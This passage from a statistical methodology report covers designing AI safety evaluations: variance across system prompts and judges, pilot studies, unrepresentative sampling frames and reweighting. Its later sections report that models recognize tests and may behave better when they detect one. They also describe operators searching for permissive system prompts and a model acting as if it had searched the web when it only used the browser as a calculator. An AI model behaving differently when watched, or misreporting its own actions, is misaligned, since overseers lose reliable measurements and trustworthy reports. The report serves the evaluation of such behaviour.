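Evaluators can also use a pilot to correct the interval after the test. With 10 templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 54% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect, calculated with the pilot's ICC, raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the designs with fewer than 100 templates. Resampling whole templates from the 10 in the test gave only 85% coverage.

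The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu suggests that either the pilot was too small to estimate the ICC of pass@16 or the simple formula leaves out parts of the design that matter more for this measure, but could not tell which. A safety evaluator would face the same difficulty when estimating the chance that a user who repeats a request 16 times gets at least one harmful answer.

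The coding test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 software repositories and public results for many earlier systems. Qiu used the results of 10 randomly chosen systems to predict how much more the scores of 119 others would vary if 40 tasks came from only two repositories. The predicted ratio was 1.27, and the median measured ratio was 1.25. Predictions from three systems were nearly as accurate as those from ten. The ratio differed considerably between systems, so the prediction suits a typical system.

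Neither test involved refusals or system prompts, and harm rates near 4% may be harder to plan for than the scores in these tests. Qiu also warns that an ICC is specific to a combination of model and benchmark, so a developer that has estimated the spread for an old model should treat that estimate only as a starting point for a new model.

In a third test, Qiu grouped the problems of the MATH-500 benchmark by subject and difficulty, and the formula again predicted roughly how much the score varied. This result can be misread, because the variation came from each draw containing a different mix of subjects and levels. Fixing the mix removed this source of variation, and an evaluator can do the same with types of system prompt. If differences between persona, customer service and coding prompts account for 3 of the 9 squared points of variance in the running example, sampling each type in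 proportion to its share of the population lowers the standard error from 0.91 to 0.82 points.

### Judges in the budget

Testing more system prompts does not reduce the error from a judge that is too strict or too lenient. Suppose the average verdict on the same responses has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across suitable judges. Using a single judge then adds 1 squared point to the variance of the mean, more than the 0.825 from sampling system prompts and responses. The standard error rises from 0.91 to 1.35 points with one judge, or to 1.08 with three.

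Messing used the variance components from AILuminate, described earlier, to project the standard error of 360 possible designs. The starting point was 141 pairs of request and response, one wording of the judge's instructions and one judge. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Design | Cost | Projected change in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer pairs, more judges | Same | 9% lower |
| 141 pairs, 3 wordings, 3 judges | 9 times | 49% lower |
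| 141 pairs, 5 wordings, 3 judges, 8 repetitions | 120 times | A further 5% lower |

Repeating the same judgment was therefore a poor use of money. The projections come from a fitted model, and its estimate of how much judges differ is based on only three judges. If those three were a random sample, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges would run from about half the estimate to six times it. The results therefore support using a second and third judge more strongly than they support any exact percentage.

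Messing also simulated ways to allocate an evaluation budget on MMLU, the knowledge test, which needs no judge. A pilot suggested sampling new questions until none were left, then varying the wording of the instructions. Asking each question three times in the same way gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large at every budget.

More items cannot make up for having a single judge when judges disagree about which systems are better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 scores of answers to open-ended questions. The objects of measurement were up to 59 systems, mostly combinations of 14 models with three prompt configurations. With one judge and unlimited questions, the generalizability coefficient approaches:

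G = σ²(systems) / [σ²(systems) + σ²(systems × judges)]

The interaction between systems and judges describes how far a particular judge favours particular systems. This term is divided by the number of judges, so adding judges reduces it, but adding questions does not.

On a benchmark called MT-Bench, with its own scoring instructions, G could not exceed 0.798 with one judge. To reach 0.75, an evaluator needed 77 questions with one judge or 30 questions with two. To reach 0.80, no number of questions was enough with one judge. Anand also calculated the best way to spend a fixed number of judgments on each system for MT-Bench:

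| Judgments per system | Questions | Judges | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 360 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,080 | 108 | 10 | 1 |

These numbers depend heavily on the judges and the scoring method. With a generic scale from 0 to 5, the limit for MT-Bench was 0.60 across nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 across the six current judges. When judges chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough, although this estimate used only 11 systems. Judges also favoured whichever answer came first, by 8.6 percentage points. A safety evaluator could use such comparisons to determine which of two models is safer, but not to estimate a harm rate.

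Anand measured the quality of answers, and judges may agree more or less about whether a response is harmful than about how good it is. The same algebra still applies, though, and comparisons of models under a single system prompt are limited in the same kind of way. In Anand's data, 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench lay between prompt configurations of the same model, which suggests that differences between setups can be large.

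### From a pilot to a final design

Projections from a small study can be very uncertain. Gringras projected that G for the safety of models would rise from 0.25 to 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks instead of 4 of each. But the original estimate was so uncertain that the larger study might be unnecessary or far too small. An evaluator should therefore plan with a range of variances. The following procedure uses the running example as the pilot and assumes that a new system prompt uses as much of the budget as 20 responses.

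1. **Choose the quantity and the precision.** Here the evaluator wants the population mean with a standard error of 0.5 points. If the spread also matters, the evaluator should set a target for that too, because it calls for more responses under each system prompt.

2. **Estimate the variances.** Results for earlier models are a cheap source. Without them, the evaluator needs a pilot with several responses under each system prompt. In Qiu's mathematics test, pilots based on 15 to 24 questions usually predicted the error to within about 16%, while pilots based on 6 could be wrong by 38%. To separate the sources of variance described earlier, the evaluator should send some requests under several system prompts, repeat some of them and have a second judge label some of the responses.

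3. **Calculate the design for low, middle and high estimates of the spread.** The pilot with 20 system prompts gave an estimate of 3 points and an interval of 1.4 to 5.3. The last column below uses 30 responses under each system prompt, near the best number for the middle estimate.

| Spread between system prompts | Best number of responses under each | System prompts needed with 30 responses each |
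|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 62 | 59 |
| 3 points | 29 | 86 |
| 5.3 points | 16 | 160 |

4. **Decide how much risk to accept.** With 86 system prompts, the standard error would be 0.5 points if the pilot's estimate is right, but 0.68 if the spread is really 5.3 points. With 160, it would be at most about 0.5 anywhere in this range, at nearly twice the cost.

5. **Check for limits that more system prompts cannot remove.** If the evaluator has only 50 different requests, the target of 0.5 points is out of reach, because the requests alone contribute 0.71. The evaluator would need at least 100 requests even with unlimited system prompts, and more in practice. A single judge can impose a similar limit.

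6. **Collect the final sample and update the plan.** The pilot's system prompts can count towards the total if the evaluator drew them at random from the same population and the model, requests and judges have not changed. The evaluator can also re-estimate the spread partway through and add system prompts if it is larger than expected. Medical researchers call this an internal pilot, and *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that nobody has established how early an interim ICC is stable enough to use. The evaluator should write down the rule for adding system prompts in advance and base it on the estimated variances. Stopping as soon as the mean harm rate looks acceptable would bias the result downwards.

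A pilot can take more model calls than the test it is meant to plan. Qiu's mathematics pilot took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems. A pilot that large makes sense for a developer that will test many versions of a model on the same population of system prompts, since each test also provides variance estimates for planning the next.

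## What if the tested system prompts do not represent the deployed ones?

The intervals and sample sizes so far assume that the evaluator draws system prompts at random from the prompt population. In practice, evaluators draw from a sampling frame, which is whatever list of system prompts they can get, such as a public collection of leaked ones. The intervals account for random variation in which prompts are drawn from that frame, but not for any difference between the frame and the system prompts that operators actually use.

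Testing more system prompts from the same sampling frame does not reduce the difference between that frame's mean harm rate and the mean for deployed system prompts. Suppose the mean is 4% for a large public collection but 4.5% for deployed system prompts. The evaluator collects 50 responses under each tested system prompt and calculates an ordinary 95% interval.

| System prompts tested | Standard error | Chance that the interval contains the deployed mean |
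|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 points | 91% |
| 100 | 0.41 points | 77% |
| 500 | 0.18 points | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.09 points | Almost zero |

With 20 system prompts, the interval is so wide that an error of half a percentage point hardly matters, but with 2,000, the same error would almost certainly put the true rate outside the reported range of about 3.8% to 4.2%. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on this problem, quotes the advice that error bars should show total error, not just sampling error.

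### The error of a non-random sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the total error of a sample mean:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of harm rates across the population. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between a system prompt's harm rate and an indicator that is 1 if the prompt is in the sample and 0 if not. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the evaluator obtained the sample.

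Suppose operators use 10,000 system prompts whose harm rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An evaluator has 2,000 of them and knows their rates exactly, so f is 0.2 and the square root is 2. If the sample mean is half a percentage point too low, ρ must be −0.083. A random sample of 36 system prompts would typically be just as accurate, even though most researchers would call a correlation of that size negligible.

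Random sampling works well because it keeps ρ very close to zero, typically about 1/√N in size for a population of N, or 0.01 here. Without random sampling, ρ need not shrink as the population grows, so a given ρ reduces accuracy more in a larger population. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies the same formula to large surveys of vaccination.

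An evaluator needs outside information to estimate ρ, because every system prompt in the sample has the same inclusion value, 1. If a developer published the mean harm rate across its deployments, outsiders could calculate ρ for a public collection of system prompts and use it as a rough guide to that collection's error for the next model. Meng suggests using ρ from one election in the same way for the next.

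The formula assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes by judges. It also applies only to averages, which limits its use for developers worried about their worst deployments. Meng describes finding an equivalent for a population's maximum or minimum as an open problem.

### Where evaluators can find system prompts

Several research groups have assembled collections that an evaluator could use as a sampling frame. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merged four community collections of leaked, reconstructed and officially published system prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) combined official documentation with popular repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) extracted prompts from software on GitHub. *A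 Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) sampled custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store.

| Source | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patsakis and colleagues | 407 system prompts from 62 vendors | Operators whose system prompts nobody has leaked or published |
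| Neumann and colleagues | 1,309 public prompts | Companies that keep theirs private, which most do |
| Basmov and colleagues | 57,640 prompts in code | Closed-source and enterprise software, languages other than Python, and all but two ways of calling a model |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 14,904 custom GPTs | Products outside the store, and custom GPTs published after March 2024 |
| Prompts written by evaluators or models | Any number | Whatever their authors did not think of |

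Some of these collections are more concentrated than their totals suggest. In the collection of Neumann and colleagues, 1,107 of the 1,309 prompts come from the custom-GPT folder of a single repository, so an average over the whole collection would mostly reflect the custom GPTs that the repository's owner gathered. Neumann and colleagues selected repositories by popularity and call the result "indicative rather than exhaustive". In the collection of Patsakis and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 210 of the 407 files, and only five files are for search or research assistants.

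Many of the prompts that Basmov and colleagues found are not system prompts. About 20,700 come from a programming tool that doesn't record whether a text is a system prompt or a user's message. It is also unclear from a public repository whether anyone uses the product.

Ogundoyin and colleagues came closest to random sampling. They took a random 5% sample of the 349,000 custom GPTs found by an earlier crawl of the store. Of the 16,717 in that sample, 1,813 were no longer available. This loss matters if the population is every custom GPT that was public in March 2024, because OpenAI may have removed some for breaking its rules, but not if it is only those from the crawl that are still running. The store lists each GPT's category and number of conversations, which could be used to weight the sample.

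A collection of system prompts may cover a deployed product without containing the text that product uses. Patsakis and colleagues compared the system prompts that Anthropic published for five models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words, with 35% of the text about safety policy. The leaked ones averaged about 20,200 words, with 9% about safety policy and more than half about tools. An evaluator who tests only the published text might therefore use a prompt more focused on safety than the deployed one. However, the leaked versions may also be inaccurate, since nobody outside Anthropic can verify them.

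System prompts written for a test avoid these problems, but they depend on what their writer can imagine. Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 of them, which gives very precise estimates, but only for the kinds of assistant that model tends to invent.

### Copies, private prompts and familiar tests

Public collections of system prompts often contain the same document more than once. Patsakis and colleagues looked for files from the same vendor that shared most of their five-word sequences, and found 29 groups of near-duplicates covering 66 files. Keeping one file from each group leaves 370 distinct documents. If the duplicated documents had a harm rate of 8% and the others 4%, removing the extra copies would lower the average from 4.6% to 4.3%.

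An evaluator should remove duplicate prompts that exist only because two collectors saved the same file, but keep those that exist because many operators use the same template. Vendors also reuse each other's text. RooCode is a coding assistant built from the open-source assistant Cline, and 54% of the five-word sequences in its system prompt also appear in Cline's, so the two prompts are not independent draws.

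Private system prompts are harder to deal with because outsiders don't know whether they are riskier than public ones. They may be more permissive, because companies that publish their prompts may be unusually careful. Leaked prompts also tend to come from famous products, whose owners have a reputation to protect, while an obscure operator may have copied a few lines from a forum. But a bank's private prompt might well be stricter than anything in the collections, so without data even the sign of ρ is uncertain.

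A published system prompt may also have been in the tested model's training data. Training could have taught the model to refuse under that exact text, which would make it look safer than it is. The training data could also have included published examples of bad behaviour under the same text, which would make the model more likely to imitate them. The evaluator can check by testing reworded versions with the same instructions and comparing the harm rates. A large difference would suggest that the published text no longer represents similar system prompts in deployment.

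Models can also recognize a test from its format. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each traditional evaluation as evaluation, but only 5.4% of conversations from real ChatGPT traffic. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would have a lower harm rate in the test than in deployment, even under the same system prompt.

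### Reweighting by type

If the sample contains the right types of system prompt in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can correct the mean. Suppose 15 of the 20 tested system prompts are of one type, with an average harm rate of 3%, and the other 5 are of a second type, with an average of 7%. The simple average is (15 × 3 + 5 × 7)/20, or 4%. If the second type carries 60% of traffic, the rate for deployment is:

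0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 7% = 5.4%

The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on five system prompts. If measured harm rates vary equally within both types, the standard error rises from about 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. The calculation also relies on several conditions that the test results can't confirm.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Correct rate in that case |
|---|---|---|
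| The traffic shares are right | The second type really carries 70% of traffic | 5.8% |
| Within each type, tested system prompts are about as risky as untested ones | Private prompts are riskier, so the second type's true mean is 9% | 6.6% |
| Within each type, risk is unrelated to traffic | The busiest products of the second type are safer, so its traffic-weighted mean is 5% | 4.2% |

The evaluator must also classify deployed system prompts the same way as tested ones, and test each type with requests like those it receives in deployment.

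Traffic shares are rarely public. The proportions in a collection can't replace them, because a collection contains only what people leaked or shared. Coding assistants make up 27% of the files that Patsakis and colleagues collected, but that figure doesn't measure how many operators run coding assistants or how many people use them.

Meng shows that unequal weights, even when they reduce bias, increase the second factor in his formula from √((1 − f)/f) to √((1 − f + CV²)/f), where CV is the standard deviation of the sample's weights divided by their mean. With weights like those above and a small sample from a large population, the factor grows by about 29%, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers ρ by more than 22%. It often does, but Meng thinks estimated weights are unlikely to lower ρ to the level that random sampling achieves.

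### Types that nobody tested

Reweighting fails when the sample contains no system prompts of a type that operators use. Suppose an untested type carries 20% of traffic, and the other types average 4%. The untested type's harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0% = 3.2% and 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 100% = 23.2%

These limits require no assumption about the missing type. The evaluator can narrow them by arguing that the missing type's rate is below some maximum, for example, because no known type of system prompt has a mean rate above 15%.

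| Traffic under the untested type | No assumption | Its rate is at most 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% to 5.9% | 3.9% to 4.2% |
| 5% | 3.8% to 8.8% | 3.8% to 4.6% |
| 20% | 3.2% to 23.2% | 3.2% to 6.2% |

All these ranges treat the 4% as exact, so sampling error would widen them further.

A small sample from the missing type improves the estimate far more than a large one from the types already tested. If the evaluator tested five representative system prompts of the missing type and measured an average of 6%, the overall estimate would be 4.4%. Uncertainty about that type would contribute only about 0.4 points to the standard error, because the type accounts for a fifth of the traffic.

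### Change over time

A sample that represents this month's system prompts may not represent next year's. The mix of types can change even if no operator edits anything. With the rates of 3% and 7% above, the overall harm rate rises from 3.8% to 4.6% if the second type grows from 20% to 40% of traffic.

Operators also rewrite their instructions. Patsakis and colleagues tracked 12 official versions of the system prompt for Anthropic's Sonnet models. The average update added or removed about 1,300 words, and recent versions are only about 3,000 words long. Neumann and colleagues describe changes that bear directly on safety. Within months, Anthropic's instructions went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of that kind. In July 2025, xAI edited the instructions of its chatbot Grok several times in a week, removing a statement about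 politically incorrect claims and then adding a similar one.

Users' requests also change, so a harm rate measured under a fixed system prompt can become outdated. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies how the requests a model receives in deployment differ from those in its fine-tuning data.

Williams and colleagues found that, in real traffic at OpenAI, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI updated its system prompts during these periods, which could explain some of the variation. They suggest testing with the most recent traffic. An evaluator who retests regularly could keep some system prompts from the previous round and replace others, to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the population.

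### Operators who look for unsafe wording

Some operators choose a system prompt because its wording weakens a model's safeguards. The earlier worst-case estimates put the expected harm rate at about 12% for an operator who tries 20 random system prompts and keeps the most permissive one, and at about 29% for one who tries 1,000. An operator who learns from each attempt, or copies a system prompt that someone else has found, will probably reach a higher harm rate than one who searches at random.

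For these operators, the relevant measure is the highest harm rate a determined operator can reach with a given amount of effort, not the average over random draws. Evaluators can measure this by having skilled testers write the most permissive system prompt they can within, say, a day. The result comes from an attack, so it shouldn't be included in the average as if it came from an ordinary deployment.

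A forecast of total harm can still combine the two kinds of result. Suppose 1% of operators look for unsafe wording and reach a harm rate of 50%, while the rest average 4%. The mean across operators is about 4.5%. But people with harmful requests will seek out the products of that 1%. If those products receive 30% of all harmful requests, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 17.8%. This forecast depends mostly on the 30% share and the 50% harm rate, and a random-effects model of ordinary system prompts cannot supply either number.

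Operators of this kind also react to the developer. If the developer blocks one wording, they will look for another, so last month's harm rates may be poor predictors of next month's.

### Can random effects describe a convenience sample?

A critic could argue that random effects are meaningless for the available collections. The effect u_s is supposed to represent a draw from a population, but the collections contain whichever system prompts somebody managed to extract or a company chose to publish. The estimated spread would then describe only the collection, and a prediction interval would have no known chance of containing the rate for a new operator's system prompt.

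Defenders can reply that the model requires exchangeability, not random sampling. Once the model includes a term for type, the evaluator assumes that the tested system prompts of a type are not systematically riskier or safer than the untested ones. Meng allows a similar exception when people decide whether to answer a survey by flipping a coin unrelated to their opinions, because the respondents are then as good as a random sample. For system prompts, the claim would be that within a type, a prompt's chance of being leaked is unrelated to its harm rate.

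An evaluator can check part of that claim by comparing sources. If leaked customer-service prompts average 2% and customer-service prompts from GitHub average 6%, at least one source is unrepresentative. If the averages are similar, the claim becomes more plausible, but both sources could still differ from the private system prompts that neither contains.

The critic's argument is weakest against an estimate of the mean from a small sample, because with 20 system prompts, sampling error is likely to be larger than a modest frame error. The argument is much stronger against estimates of the spread or of the riskiest deployments. Suppose a tenth of system prompts have a harm rate of 13% and the rest 3%, as in the earlier population. A frame that misses the risky tenth gives a mean of 3%, which is only one percentage point too low, but it also gives a spread of zero and implies that no deployment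 has a rate above 10%.

Dropping the random effects wouldn't solve the problem, because the interval would become narrower and most readers would still apply the result to deployment. It is more useful to report how large the frame error would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a developer requires a mean harm rate below 6%, and a test of 200 system prompts gives an interval of 3.4% to 4.6%. The conclusion holds unless the frame's mean is more than 1.4 points too low. If there are 10,000 deployed system prompts, an error of 1.4 points corresponds in Meng's formula to a correlation (ρ) of about −0.07 between whether a prompt was tested and its harm rate. Readers can then judge whether a selection effect of that size is plausible.

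### Leaving out a type or a vendor

An evaluator can test how well results carry over to an unfamiliar type of system prompt by leaving out one type at a time. If the 20 system prompts in the running example fall into five types of four each, the evaluator uses the mean rates of four types to calculate a 95% prediction interval for the fifth.

| Type left out | Its measured harm rate | Mean of the other four | Prediction interval |
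|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2% | 4.5% | 0% to 13.0% |
| Coding | 3% | 4.3% | 0% to 13.6% |
| Tutoring | 3% | 4.3% | 0% to 13.6% |
| Writing help | 4% | 4.0% | 0% to 13.6% |
| Persona | 8% | 3.0% | 0.1% to 5.9% |

The prediction fails for personas. If the frame had contained no personas, the evaluator would have been too confident about them, and may be equally wrong about a type that is missing from the actual frame. One failure in five is weak evidence against the method, since it would happen by chance about a fifth of the time even if the method worked perfectly. The four successes are also weak evidence for it, because the intervals are so wide that almost any plausible rate would fall inside them. The check has only five types to test, so adding more system prompts of those types would do little to improve it.

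Leaving out single system prompts at random is a much easier test than leaving out a whole type, because the remaining sample usually contains similar prompts of the same type or from the same vendor, which can make the prediction succeed. This easier test shows how well the model predicts system prompts from the same sampling frame, while leaving out a whole type imitates a gap in the frame.

The same check works for vendors and sources. In the collection of Patsakis and colleagues, an evaluator could remove every file from OpenAI or Anthropic and see how much the mean and the spread change. The evaluator should also remove files for products built on that vendor's text. If one vendor determines the result, the evaluator has learned more about that vendor than about operators in general.

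### What providers could do with their own traffic

A company that hosts a model can avoid most of these problems by sampling from the system prompts that its customers use. If it draws them at random, 200 system prompts with 50 responses each would estimate the mean with a standard error of about 0.3 points. If it draws each system prompt with a probability proportional to the number of harmful requests that prompt receives, the simple average estimates the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

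Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have shown that a provider can do something similar with users' conversations. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last response, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the replacements to forecast the rate in the new model's deployment, then compared the forecast with the actual rate after release.

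The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. So an outdated public dataset can still be informative, especially about the direction of a difference between models.

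Good coverage of traffic didn't guarantee a good forecast. In one behaviour, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, although the simulation did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

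The study's main forecasts also leave out API traffic, which matters most for untested system prompts because operators send their own system prompts through the API. The forecasts cover only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and they exclude ChatGPT Enterprise as well. Privacy commitments to business customers may make a similar study of API traffic difficult, but the provider could run the tests internally and publish only totals.

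Four kinds of figure would be particularly useful to outsiders:

- the share of traffic and of harmful requests under each type of system prompt, which would let them reweight their own tests;
- the mean and spread of harm rates within each type;
- the mean harm rate under a public collection, tested with the same requests and judge, which would reveal that collection's frame error;
- the share of traffic that the provider could not sample, which would let them calculate limits like those for an untested type.

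Random sampling from traffic would still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and using weights to correct for the oversampling. A provider could do the same with system prompts that its monitoring has flagged, as long as it records how likely each one was to be sampled.
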